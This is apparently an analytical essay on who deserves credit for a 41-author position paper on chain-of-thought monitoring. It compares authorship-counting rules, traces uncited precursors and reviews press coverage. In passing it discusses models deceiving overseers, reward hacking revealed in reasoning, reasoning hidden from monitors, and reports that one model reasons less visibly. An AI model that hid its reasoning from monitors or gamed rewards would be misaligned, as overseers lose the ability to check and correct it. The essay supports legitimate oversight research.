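The crudest rule is full counting, in which every author gets credit for a whole paper, so one paper with 41 authors produces 41 credits. Hagen (2008), in *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit*, calls this inflated counting and shows its effect on the *h*-index, a popular score equal to the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. In a sample of 20 scientists at one Norwegian institution, 17 scored higher under full counting than when coauthors split the credit equally. The top score was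 20 under full counting and 10 under equal splitting. Publication lists work in much the same way, since the position paper gets a full entry on both Korbak's list and Zaremba's.

Under equal shares, each of the 41 authors gets 1/41 of the credit, or about 2.4%, and Google DeepMind's eleven together get 27%. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* quotes the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who argued that authors must divide the credit for a paper, equally unless there is evidence to the contrary. Price hoped this would deter people from "coining false brownie points". *Fair ranking of researchers and research teams* considers equal shares appropriate for alphabetical lists whose authors want to stress that they contributed about equally. Equal shares are a reasonable guess for the 36, but they give Korbak and Balesni no more credit for writing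 the paper than anyone else gets for signing it.

Harmonic counting gives more credit to names nearer the front. The author in position *i* gets

share = (1/*i*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

With 41 authors, the sum in the second pair of brackets is about 4.30. Korbak, listed first, gets 1/4.30, or 23%. Balesni, second, gets half as much, and Barnes, third, gets a third as much, or 7.7%. Zaremba, 38th, gets 0.6%. Barnes gets more than 12 times as much credit as Zaremba because of where their surnames fall in the alphabet. *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* concludes that giving extra credit to the first author is clearly a bad strategy in fields where alphabetical lists are common. The same objection applies to the alphabetical part of this list.

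Hagen knew that the rule depends on authors being listed in order of contribution, and found no sign of alphabetical order in the Norwegian sample. Under the scheme, authors who are listed next to each other and contributed equally split their combined credit equally, which gives Korbak and Balesni 17.4% each. If the 36 do the same, each gets 1.8%, and a surname early in the alphabet no longer brings more credit.

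Baker, Shah and Mikulik would still get only 0.6% each, about a third as much as any of the people they outrank. In some fields, such as biomedicine, the last author often counts as roughly equal to the first. For those cases, Hagen moves the last author up next to the first before splitting the credit. If the three senior authors move up beside Korbak and Balesni, the five get 10.6% each and the other 36 get 1.3% each. This comes closer to Korbak's account than any of the other calculations, but choosing this method requires already knowing his account, or at least the conventions of the field.

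The formula is also arbitrary. *Axiomatic Quantification of Co-authors' Relative Contributions* (2010) argues that there is no reason to assume that the author in position *k* contributes 1/*k* as much as the first author. The assumption is extreme for a list of 41 authors, since it implies that the first did 41 times as much as the last. *Generalized Linear Weights for Sharing Credits Among Multiple Authors* (2010) derives the general result that this ratio equals the number of authors.

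Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, ignore the order of names and look at what later researchers cite. They reason that if people who cite a joint paper keep citing one author's other work along with it, they probably regard the paper as part of that author's research. The method gives author *i* the credit

*c*ᵢ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over every paper *j* that later papers cite together with the joint one. *s*ⱼ is the number of later papers that cite both, and *A*ᵢⱼ is author *i*'s equal share of paper *j*, or zero if they didn't write it. The joint paper itself counts as one of these papers, with its own number of citations as *s*. The last step is to scale the results so that the coauthors' credits add up to 100%.

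Suppose ten later papers cite the position paper. Six of them also cite Baker and colleagues' experiment of March 2025, and four also cite Lanham's post of August 2022. (These numbers are invented.)

- The position paper has a weight of 10, which its 41 authors divide equally, so each gets 0.24.
- The experiment has a weight of 6 and nine authors, so each of them gets 0.67. Only the five who also signed the position paper count, among them Baker and Zaremba.
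- Those five now have 0.91 each and the other 36 signatories still have 0.24 each. The total is 13.33.
- Each of the five therefore gets 6.8% of the credit, and everyone else gets 1.8%.

Korbak is among those with 1.8%. Citations to the experiment have moved credit for the joint paper from one of its writers to people who had already worked on the subject, regardless of what they contributed to this paper.

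Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel prizes, and its top-ranked authors matched the laureates in 51 of them. Its failure on the 2011 physics prize resembles the position paper's situation. It gave the most credit for both winning papers to a researcher who had coauthored both but led neither. The method can rank someone who signs many papers on a subject above the person who contributed most to a particular one.

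The results for five people look like this:

| Person | Position | Full counting | Equal shares | Harmonic, by position | Co-citation, with the invented counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | 1st | 100% | 2.4% | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Barnes | 3rd | 100% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| Zaremba | 38th | 100% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| Baker | 39th, senior | 100% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| Lanham | Not listed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

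Korbak gets nearly 40 times as much credit as Zaremba under one rule and just over a quarter as much under another, though the facts about the work are the same in both cases.

### People outside the list

All four rules divide the credit for a paper among its listed authors, so Lanham gets none under any of them. Neither does Silen Naihin, whose team built the first working monitor in 2023. The co-citation example includes a post with a weight of 4 that Lanham wrote alone. She would have had a credit of 4 for it, more than four times as much as any signatory, but the calculation discards this because she didn't sign the position paper.

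Shen and Barabási have a partial answer, since they also used their method to compare researchers who never published together. The comparison uses later papers that cite at least one work by each researcher. Their main example is the theory of the Higgs boson, on which six physicists published three papers in 1964. François Englert and Robert Brout published first, Peter Higgs followed and predicted the particle, and a team including Tom Kibble came last. The method gave Higgs the most credit, then Kibble, then Englert, whereas the Nobel committee chose Higgs and Englert.

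Someone could compare Lanham with the signatories in the same way, but would first have to know that she belongs in the comparison, and the position paper's author list doesn't show that. The comparison would also depend on later researchers citing her post, and Shen and Barabási took their data from databases of journal papers. It would also measure reputation more than priority. Kibble ranked ahead of Englert even though Kibble's team published last. Shen and Barabási warn that their method captures only how the community perceives each person's contribution.

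That perception also reinforces itself. Most of the laureates they studied gained credit relative to their coauthors in the three years after the prize, because the award changed what people cited. A paper with 41 prominent signatories could plausibly have a similar but milder effect, drawing citations toward the signatories' other work and away from people who wrote about the subject earlier and did not sign.

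### Authors or supporters

The author list is a poor record of who did the work, but Korbak and Balesni had another use for it. Kokotajlo wrote under the announcement that the paper had created "common knowledge" of the dangers of training the CoT to look nice or moving to architectures that reason without text, and he called this "a start". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know this, and so on. This is why having signatories at rival companies helped.

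Each additional author from another company adds to the common knowledge, even if that person never worked on the draft. This purpose may also explain the paper's odd timing. Hase and Potts, in the Stanford AI Lab history, remark that agenda papers with this many authors usually try to correct years of slow progress, while this one came only four months after the phrase "CoT monitoring" first appeared in a preprint. Waiting years would have made little sense if the aim was to reach agreement before companies had a strong commercial reason to give up readable reasoning.

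Some ways of scoring authorship would give the organizers less credit the more coauthors they gathered. Angelakis (2026), in *The α-Index*, proposes giving first authors 67% of the credit and senior authors 23%, but divides the senior authors' share by the number of people in the middle of the list. This is meant to discourage senior researchers from adding names that belong in the acknowledgments. On the position paper, Baker, Shah and Mikulik would share 23% if there were one person in the middle. With 36, they share 0.6%, or about 0.2% each, while each of the 36 gets 0.9%. Angelakis accepts that the penalty may be too harsh for large collaborations and offers gentler versions. But every version penalizes a long list, which was much of the benefit of a paper meant to display agreement.

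The organizers could have displayed the agreement without making everyone an author. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it without anybody treating them as its authors. The position paper already listed four people separately, including Hinton, whose support was as visible on the first page as anyone's. If it had listed Korbak and Balesni as authors, Baker, Shah and Mikulik as senior authors, and 36 other people as "signatories", readers would have learned just as much about who agreed and much more about who wrote it. Later papers would still have cited it as "Korbak et al."

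One good argument for the list as it stands is that authorship requires more of people than a signature does. Guidance for medical journals, which Angelakis summarizes, requires authors to contribute substantially, draft or revise the text, approve the final version and take responsibility for the integrity of the work. No such guidance governed the position paper, and outsiders can't tell how many of the 36 would have met the first two conditions. Still, a researcher who becomes an author has a stronger reason to read a draft carefully and to object to what they can't defend. If Shah regretted the phrasing of one sentence in a paper he helped to lead, 36 people who had only signed it might have had many more such regrets.

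The other argument is that an author list can survive being copied into a catalog when other credits don't. The AI Security Institute's page about the paper lists all 41 authors in order, but omits the marks for equal first and senior authors and leaves out the endorsers, including Hinton. If the 36 authors in the middle had been listed separately as signatories, a page like this would probably have shown only five authors, and visitors wouldn't have known that people from Meta, Amazon and METR had agreed. The drawback of listing the 36 as authors is that visitors can't tell from the page that their role differed from Korbak's.

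On balance, a separate list would have served the paper's readers at least as well, and making everyone an author helped mainly when others reproduced the names without the rest of the page. The organizers could have had nearly all the benefits of both approaches by keeping the 41 authors and adding two sentences about who wrote the text and who advised. Those sentences would have clarified the credit among the signatories but would not have credited Lanham or Naihin, whom a position paper would normally credit in its references.

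## What the paper cites, and how the idea reached its authors

Korbak and colleagues don't cite Lanham's 2022 proposal, the monitor that Naihin and colleagues built in 2023, or MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project. They also leave out early work by several of their own signatories, so they probably weren't trying to hide where the idea came from. At least one signatory knew about Lanham's proposal by March 2023, and two had discussed the work with her before she published it. But nobody has documented how the idea reached Korbak and Balesni, who wrote the text.

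### Who is in the reference list

The July 2025 version of the paper has 43 references. Of these, 26 have at least one of the 41 signatories as an author. Five have only organizations as authors: Anthropic, DeepSeek, METR, OpenAI, and the American and British AI safety institutes, which wrote one report together. The other 12 are by people who did not sign.

These counts use full names because surnames alone would make them wrong. One cited paper has Rusheb Shah as an author, not Rohin Shah, and another has Brian Chen, not Mark Chen. Tomasz and Tomek Korbak are the same person. Adding the four endorsers would not change the counts, since every reference that names one of them also names a signatory.

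Self-citations make up 60% of the paper's references, mostly because the author list is so long. Its 41 authors are well known in a small field and could hardly write about that field without citing each other. Only four of the 43 references name Korbak or Balesni, and only ten name any of the five lead authors. The other 16 self-citations name only people from the alphabetical middle of the author list.

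Most of the references are also recent, with 32 dated 2024 or 2025. The 11 older ones cover subjects such as the Transformer, prompting, process supervision and tests of faithfulness, and none is mainly about catching misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' March 2025 experiment six times, twice as often as any other work. They use it as evidence that models write about their cheating in the CoT, that monitors do better when they can read the CoT, and that training can damage monitorability. They cite Lanham and colleagues' 2023 paper twice, both times for its tests of faithfulness. A reader would not learn from these citations that Lanham had proposed monitoring chains of thought a year before that paper.

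Finding out would not take long, because Lanham has published only two posts on LessWrong: the proposal on 3 August 2022 and one about the faithfulness research on 18 July 2023.

The passage that introduces CoT monitoring matters more than any of these totals. Korbak and colleagues call it a unique opportunity and define a CoT monitor in the next sentence, without a citation for either. The first citation comes one sentence later, to Greenblatt and colleagues' work on untrusted models, for what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. Korbak and colleagues don't credit anybody with the idea of a CoT monitor, not even Baker, one of their senior authors, and they don't claim to have invented it. Readers can't tell whether the idea is new or so familiar that it needs no source.

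### Who is missing

The table covers earlier work on whether and how people could oversee a model's written reasoning.

| Earlier work | Signatories among its authors | Cited in the position paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues on monitoring, 2021 | Hendrycks | No |
| MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, 2021 | None | No |
| Ought on supervising process, 2022 | None | No |
| Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | None | No |
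| Lanham's proposal, August 2022 | None | No |
| Uesato and colleagues on process supervision, 2022 | Irving | Yes |
| Roger's *Translucent Thoughts* post, March 2023 | Roger | No |
| Lightman and colleagues on process supervision, 2023 | Baker | Yes |
| Lanham and colleagues on faithfulness, July 2023 | Hubinger, Perez | Yes |
| Roger and Greenblatt on hidden reasoning, 2023 | Both | No |
| Naihin and colleagues' monitor, November 2023 | None | No |
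| Kokotajlo and Demski on separate models, November 2024 | Kokotajlo | No |
| Baker and colleagues' experiment, March 2025 | Baker, Farhi, Madry, Pachocki, Zaremba | Yes |

The four works in the table that the position paper cites are all papers that report experiments on chains of thought, and most of the uncited ones are posts or essays. That difference explains the choice of citations better than favoritism does. All four cited works have a signatory among their authors, which looks bad, but the position paper also omits four works by signatories, including the post in which Roger set out most of claim B. Elsewhere it cites outsiders freely, for instance Li and colleagues for the mathematics. The difference doesn't explain why it omits Naihin and colleagues, whose paper includes an experiment.

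Roger, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks are listed as authors on the position paper, so they could at least contribute their earlier ideas directly. Lanham and Naihin are not listed, and the paper does not cite them for those ideas.

### Innocent explanations

The paper is short and its authors were making recommendations, so they didn't need to discuss earlier proposals. But citing one would have added only a line or two to a list of 43 references.

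The paper twice cites a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, that Balesni and Hobbhahn helped write. This weakens another possible excuse, that academic authors seldom cite forum posts. Six of the references are to material published only on websites, including an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and a post by Roger on an Anthropic blog.

A better explanation is that Korbak and colleagues were writing about reasoning models, which did not exist in 2022. They trust the CoT of an ordinary prompted model less, and on that basis one could see Lanham's proposal as being about a different kind of system. But they also rely on her 2023 tests, which used a model that predates reasoning models, so they did not apply this distinction consistently.

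Carelessness probably played a part too. The reference list dates the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to October 2024, although Anthropic released that model in February 2025. The paper also has 41 authors, and each could easily have assumed that somebody else had checked the literature. Roger had listed Lanham's proposal among the work closest to his own, and he or Hubinger could have suggested adding it. Perhaps one of them did, but nobody outside the group has seen the drafts.

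This would have been easy to avoid. A sentence such as "Lanham (2022) proposed an early version of this approach" would have fit next to the definition of a CoT monitor without weakening the argument.

### Hase and Potts's history

Peter Hase and Christopher Potts published the fullest account of the idea's history on the Stanford AI Lab's blog in 2026. They wanted to know how a new research problem had matured so quickly. Developers were by then using "CoT monitoring" in production, about a year after the term first appeared in a preprint, by Baker and colleagues.

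Hase and Potts trace the idea to two older lines of work. One is testing complex systems for failures that appear only in real use, a concern that Hendrycks and colleagues brought to machine learning in 2021. The other is research on models that explain themselves, starting with papers by Ling and colleagues and Camburu and colleagues. Phil Blunsom was the last author of both papers. Hase and Potts also mention work from 2018 on explanations for self-driving cars, although those explanations, unlike a CoT, did not precede the decision.

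Hase and Potts connect the two lines through the idea of being right for the right reasons. A model that reaches correct answers by sound reasoning is more likely to keep doing so in unfamiliar situations, so someone who can read the reasoning needs to check fewer inputs to find out whether the model works as intended. Lanham wanted to catch a model that was deceiving people, whereas Hase and Potts start from the wider problem of models that behave unpredictably after release.

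They rank Naihin and colleagues first, calling their work the "landmark demonstration" of CoT monitoring. They say Lanham had developed the idea in 2022, and quote her sentence about automated tools that scan a model's reasoning. But nobody built such a tool for another year, and they give more weight to the working system. When they sum up the history at the end, they mention early commentary on ML safety, older research on language, and experiments from late 2023, but not Lanham's post.

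Their ranking is reasonable for a history of methods but less useful for deciding who had the idea, because a demonstration can come long after the proposal, and this one used bad outputs that people had written by hand. Anyone who reads only their opening will see Naihin's name but not Lanham's.

Hase and Potts were also close to some of the people in this history. They thank David Bau and Tomek Korbak for helpful conversations, and Bau was the last author of the paper they rank first. Hase had coauthored a 2023 paper with Korbak and a 2025 paper on faithfulness with Vlad Mikulik, the position paper's senior author. The position paper cites both. Potts has written that he learned pretty much everything he knows about CoT monitoring from Hase, so the history is closer to one expert's view than to two independent ones. These ties probably gave Hase and Potts better information than an outsider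 would have had, and they aren't evidence of bias. Hase and Potts did credit Lanham, whom Korbak did not mention in his own talk.

### The quiet period

Hase and Potts were puzzled by the sixteen months between Naihin and colleagues' paper in November 2023 and Baker and colleagues' in March 2025. They think problems that later become popular rarely lie dormant for so long. They were also surprised that the 41-author agenda followed Baker and colleagues' paper so quickly.

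Hase and Potts tentatively suggest that the subject had to wait for models like o1, which OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024. Six days later, Sprague and colleagues published a large analysis which found that models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly gained nothing from a CoT outside math, logic and coding. Hase and Potts see this as a sign that many people at the time thought a model wouldn't need a CoT to do something unsafe, a view that changed with the arrival of o1. They add that the written record makes it hard to be certain.

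The analysis by Sprague and colleagues came out ten months into the quiet period, so it can illustrate the mood but can't have caused it. The timing of o1 does fit, because Baker and colleagues published six months after its release, which is roughly how long a substantial experiment takes to plan, run and write up.

A search for "CoT monitoring" can also miss work from this period, because the older name for the subject was "externalized reasoning". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2024, has a section on externalized reasoning that discusses Lanham and colleagues' experiments. The survey calls such reasoning a naturally attractive way to understand a model, because anybody can read it without special training. It also describes a trade-off between completeness and readability, since the complete reasoning behind a complex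 task may be too long for people to evaluate, and a readable version has to leave out things that may be important.

A fast, tireless monitor would ease that problem, but the survey is discussing human readers there. So in early 2024 researchers were still thinking about readable reasoning, but they discussed it under another name, as a way to understand models, and few of them were building monitors.

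Korbak and colleagues cite a December 2024 paper by Greenblatt and others as earlier work in which researchers prompted a weaker model to act as a monitor. If that paper counts, the quiet period ended three months earlier than Hase and Potts say.

### Conversations nobody wrote down

Hase and Potts suspect that CoT monitoring, like many ideas in AI safety, began in informal conversations, probably around San Francisco and in London. Those conversations may have drawn on the literature or arisen independently of it. They say the position paper's immediate origin could simply be that some researchers started talking about a subject people were already discussing, but that "we may never know the true story".

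They acknowledge that they did not try very hard to find out. They followed the published literature rather than retracing who had said what at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the government institutes. They spoke to Korbak, who was in a position to say where he first came across the idea, but their history contains no account from him. Perhaps he didn't remember, or they didn't ask, so the missing account is poor evidence that there is none.

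Korbak says little about origins in his talk either. He mentions Baker's experiment and recent research by METR and Google DeepMind, but names nobody from before the reasoning models. The talk was only a few minutes long, so this doesn't mean much.

### Who knew whom

Lanham thanked six people for conversations about her proposal. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans, signed the position paper three years later. A third, Leo Gao, was an author of Baker and colleagues' experiment. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds had already written the oldest of the three works that Korbak and colleagues cite for the discovery of chains of thought. William Saunders co-wrote a review of interpretability research that the position paper also cites. Alex Gray is the only one of the six who neither signed the paper nor appears as an author in its reference list.

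Lanham then joined Anthropic as a research resident and continued to work on externalized reasoning. Her 2023 paper on faithfulness had 30 authors, including two signatories, Hubinger and Ethan Perez, and the endorser Samuel Bowman. Bowman and Perez appear most often in the position paper's references, seven and six times respectively. Five of the 30, including Bowman and Perez, studied the faithfulness of reasoning models with Mikulik in 2025, which connects Lanham to one of the position paper's five lead authors through a single group of colleagues.

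There are also links outside Anthropic. Roger cited her proposal in March 2023, before he coauthored anything in the position paper's reference list. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris replied to the August 2022 post in which Wentworth developed his objection to her proposal. Almost three years before the position paper came out, Shah, later one of its senior authors, was publicly arguing that an overseer might catch an AI thinking about deception.

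Naihin's team also had a connection, through Bau. He and the signatories Joseph Bloom and Neel Nanda co-wrote the interpretability review that names Saunders.

Given these links, the signatories could have learned of Lanham's proposal in many ways, and Roger did. Hubinger and Evans must have known at least some of the thinking behind it. The links don't show that Korbak or Balesni had read it, or that anyone had it in mind when they planned the paper.

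The acknowledgments also don't show who gave ideas to whom. An acknowledgment usually records only that the author had a useful conversation. Nate Soares had named Hubinger in 2021 as one of the researchers whose safety proposals assumed that people could read an AI's thoughts, so Hubinger may have given Lanham part of the idea when they talked.

The field was so small that similar links would probably turn up for almost any safety proposal from 2022. One can't treat five familiar names out of six as evidence of influence without knowing how many signatories appear in the acknowledgments of posts unrelated to the position paper.

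### Transmission or rediscovery

The idea may have passed from the early posts to the signatories, directly or through colleagues. It is also possible that the signatories or the people around them thought of it again once reasoning models appeared, and would have done so even if nobody had written about it in 2022.

The vocabulary is some evidence that the idea spread from Lanham's post. She defined "externalized reasoning" for her readers as a prompting strategy in which a model writes out its steps. Two years later the phrase was in a large survey, and a year after that it was in the name of the position paper's central claim. Her post could have influenced Korbak even if he never read it, since people can pick up a phrase without knowing where it came from.

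Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a CoT and checking whether the answer changes, and they cite Lanham and colleagues for this test. The test grew out of the first condition in Lanham's 2022 proposal, that researchers should be able to tell whether a model's reasoning is authentic. So we don't need to infer that this part of her program reached the position paper, which cites the later version.

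Other evidence favors rediscovery. Naihin and colleagues seem to have built a monitor without knowing her work, because they needed a safe way to test an agent. Wei and colleagues had already written, in the January 2022 paper that gave the chain of thought its name, that it "provides an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". Anyone who read that and was worried about misbehaving models had most of what they needed to come up with monitoring.

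The burst of work after o1 also fits this reading. By May 2025, people at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published work that the position paper cites to show what a model's CoT can reveal about its behavior. The Meta team was building a security tool for AI agents, whereas Lanham was concerned with models that seek power. When several groups reach the same idea within months, a shared cause such as a new kind of model is a natural explanation. But the same burst would occur if the idea had been circulating for two years without a suitable model to try it on.

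Kokotajlo recalls people at OpenAI discussing the dangers of training the CoT in 2023. If he is right, the company's thinking did not begin with o1, which weakens the simplest version of the rediscovery account. OpenAI could still have reached the idea independently of Lanham, since Kokotajlo doesn't say where he or his colleagues got it.

The strongest evidence that the idea came from the early posts would be a draft, message or reading list from before July 2025 in which Korbak or Balesni mentions one of those posts. An OpenAI document dated 2023 that cites Lanham would be similar evidence for the policy behind o1. The case for rediscovery would be stronger if Korbak and Balesni said they learned of Lanham's post only afterwards, or if early notes showed them working out the idea from the behavior of a particular reasoning model. Asking them would be easy, but people sincerely forget where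 they first heard something, so a dated document would be better evidence than an interview.

On present evidence, the 41 authors most likely got the idea in different ways. Some knew the early work and presumably talked about it, while others reached the same conclusion by looking at what reasoning models wrote.

### Whether the idea would have arrived without Lanham

If the signatories rediscovered the idea, they would almost certainly have had it even without her post. She would still have been first, but her post would have made little difference to the 2025 paper.

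If the signatories got the idea from her, she had a larger role, but they might still have been able to get it elsewhere. Suppose someone guesses that there is a 60% chance the idea reached the signatories mainly through her post and, if it did, a 10% chance that nobody else would have supplied it by July 2025. They should then believe there is about a 6% chance that the position paper would have lacked its central idea without her. The second guess matters more than whether the idea came through her post, and a high figure is hard to justify because Naihin and colleagues built a monitor in November 2023 and OpenAI described monitoring in September 2024.

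Those two dates also limit how long the delay could have been without Lanham's post. People would have waited another 15 months for a working monitor, and about 25 months for a leading developer to explain why it wanted to read its models' reasoning. Nobody had a reasoning model to monitor for most of that time, so the delay might have made almost no practical difference.

The effect on research into faithfulness could have been greater. Lanham and her colleagues at Anthropic published their tests in July 2023, but this research did not depend on her alone, because Turpin, Michael and colleagues had published a different kind of test two months earlier. If everyone had waited for o1, though, the signatories would have had fewer results to build on in 2025, and would have lacked the early hint that models reveal more of their reasoning on tasks they can't do without it.

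In an interview after she joined Anthropic, Lanham said she had become more worried that advances in AI would make her work useless. Developers might find another way to give a model more time to think without producing readable text, which is the threat from new architectures in claim C. She still thought a few people should do this work as a bet that models would keep writing out their reasoning, because if models did, "we will be glad that the research has been done now".

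## How the press and later documents assign the credit

Fortune's article on the position paper names Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, who only endorsed it, but not Korbak and Balesni, who wrote it. Researchers usually cite the paper as "Korbak et al.", which omits Balesni and both endorsers. Neither the article nor the citation helps readers find Lanham or Naihin.

### The coverage in July 2025

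Nolan (2025) covered the paper in Fortune a week after it came out, in *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic*. She attributed the paper to 40 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The only author she named was Dan Hendrycks, whom she described as a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. She correctly described Hinton and Sutskever as endorsers. She didn't mention the UK AI Security Institute, where Korbak worked, or Apollo Research, where Balesni worked.

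In her Futurism article *Top AI Researchers Concerned They're Losing the Ability to Understand*, Al-Sibai gave the companies even more of the credit. She wrote that the 40 researchers were "spread across those four companies", apparently meaning Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, the four named under her headline. Google owns DeepMind, so these are three companies, and they employed 18 of the 41 signatories. Adding Anthropic brings the total to 23, which still leaves out both first authors.

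Al-Sibai also argued that the paper had brought together all of the "Big Five" firms, counting xAI because Hendrycks was an adviser to the company. But Hendrycks signed as an individual, and the paper lists him under the Center for AI Safety, not xAI.

The mistake affects her conclusion. She found it remarkable that rich companies would admit they don't feel in control of AI, and called this "a pretty strange message to market". It would be strange if the companies had written the paper, but it is much less so coming from a researcher at a government institute and another at an outside research organization, with advice and signatures from company employees.

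Other outlets named organizations but no individuals. Quartz credited researchers from "these rival labs." Tech.co, in *Big Tech Researchers Issue Strict Warning About How AI Thinks*, described the paper as a report from companies like Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and remarked that big tech firms were finally working together on something.

An organization could be mentioned for being local as well as for being famous. McGill (2025), a university in Montreal, named signatories from Meta, OpenAI and "Montreal-based Mila". Mila, an AI research institute, had only one of the 41 signatories, but it was local to McGill's readers. Like Nolan and Al-Sibai, McGill counted 40 authors. The three may have copied the number from one another or from a common source, or just rounded it.

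Nolan, Al-Sibai and Quartz gave no history of CoT monitoring, but they did not claim that the signatories had invented it. Nolan accurately described a call for more research. Quartz reported that researchers had already seen models abandon English for unintelligible shortcuts, but did not name the researchers. Such omissions are normal in a short news story about a new paper, and most readers would not have recognized Lanham's name. Leaving out the first authors' employers is harder to excuse, because a few extra words would have told readers that the paper wasn't a joint statement by AI companies.

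Bowen Baker, one of the signatories, spoke for the paper in an interview with TechCrunch, which Al-Sibai quoted. Baker called the paper "a mechanism to get more research and attention on this topic". The coverage served that purpose by drawing attention to the topic, regardless of whom it named.

### The dispute over Astra

The author list became news again in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of the AI industry, recommended the position paper in *Red Alert*, a blog post about the first of these reports, and said that "an all-star cast" had written it. When he agreed that CoT monitoring is imperfect, he also named the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who is not an author of the paper.

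Three days later, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was an author of the paper. Pachocki had warned against a race into unmonitorability, and now there was concern about his own company's model. According to the headline, the people arguing about Astra "co-wrote the warning".

Pachocki's name is in the alphabetical part of the list, and nothing public shows that he wrote any of the text. The headline writer assumed that a listed author had written the paper, as most readers would. But Pachocki deserves more credit for the warning than most of the 36, because he was also an author on Baker and colleagues' March 2025 experiment.

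Constantin's argument doesn't depend on who drafted what, though. She used the list to hold someone to a position he had taken in public, which required only that he agreed with it. Critics of the long list could easily miss this use, but an anonymous or purely institutional statement would have given her nobody to name.

Constantin also wrote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the paper's request for reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The EU published the final code on 10 July 2025, five days before the position paper, so the code can't have been a response to it, although Constantin's description could suggest that European officials took the idea from the signatories. People working on the two may well have talked.

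### Credit through employers

Organizations also take some of the credit when they list their employees' work. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, includes the position paper among its own papers, though Scale AI employed only one of the 41 signatories. The page lists all the names in order, but a visitor could easily think the company had led the project.

Job changes make this more confusing. The web page for Korbak's talk about the position paper labels him "OpenAI", his employer by then, without noting where he did the work, so someone who found the argument there could reasonably think it came from OpenAI. A year later he coauthored OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), where a symbol beside his name indicates that he did the work while at OpenAI.

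Baker gave his own talk, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He begins his abstract by calling readable reasoning "a new, yet possibly fragile, opportunity for AI safety", which is close to the position paper's subtitle, and then promises to discuss OpenAI's work. Crediting OpenAI is fair for the experiments, which it ran. But he doesn't mention the joint paper or its other authors in the abstract, so a conference visitor would have heard about the opportunity, the danger and the evidence only from OpenAI.

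### What later documents cite

Citations should be a better guide than headlines, because researchers are supposed to say where their ideas come from. The table covers five documents published between December 2025 and December 2026. It lists the sources named where each document introduces or sums up the subject, since a newcomer would look there for the origin of the idea.

The earliest two of the five documents are the Frontier Model Forum's brief and OpenAI's web page about its 13 evaluations. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* studies how training and architecture affect two rough indicators of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a CoT, and how well it can control what its CoT contains. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is an academic paper about flawed rewards. The fifth document is *Evidence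 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute report in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening.

| Document | Source named for the idea | Source named for the warning | Anything from before 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | None | "Researchers at OpenAI and across the broader industry", with a link | Turpin and colleagues, 2023, but only for the design of a test |
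| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | None for monitoring itself; Korbak and colleagues and Li and colleagues for why long reasoning needs a CoT | Baker and colleagues; Korbak and colleagues | No |
| *Reward Misspecification*, October 2026 | Korbak and colleagues | Baker and colleagues for training against a monitor; three other works for other threats | Not in its conclusion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's paper of December 2025, for the definition of monitorability | Its own results | Not where it defines the term |
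| Taylor and colleagues, December 2026 | None | The institute's own report of May 2026 | Not in its abstract |

None of these passages mentions Lanham, Naihin or Yudkowsky. The only source from before 2024 is Turpin and colleagues' study of unfaithful reasoning.

These five documents are a small, non-random sample. OpenAI published two of them, and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each employed six signatories when the position paper came out. University researchers with no ties to the signatories might cite differently. Some documents may also cite older work in their full reference lists, though readers learn little about who had the idea from a citation in the middle of a technical section.

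The definition of monitorability in the November 2026 paper leads back to OpenAI's December 2025 work. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper behind OpenAI's web page of that month, credits Baker and colleagues with showing that reading a CoT can catch reward hacking. A reader who follows these two citations reaches March 2025 without encountering work from outside OpenAI. Each citation is reasonable on its own, because each points to the most relevant recent work.

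More surprisingly, Taylor and colleagues' abstract traces the warning about losing oversight to *Loss of Oversight*, which the institute published in May 2026, ten months after the position paper. Korbak was working at the institute when the position paper came out, and Joseph Bloom, one of the report's authors, signed the position paper. If the institute's staff wanted to borrow the prestige of Hinton or of a 41-author paper, they could easily have credited the position paper instead.

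They may have been writing about something broader. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a blog post about the report, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system, whether they read its actions or its reasoning, and links this definition to the institute's own primer. OpenAI's November 2026 paper likewise says that monitorability may come from looking at a model's actions or activations. As the term comes to cover more than the CoT, a paper about the CoT alone becomes a less natural source for it.

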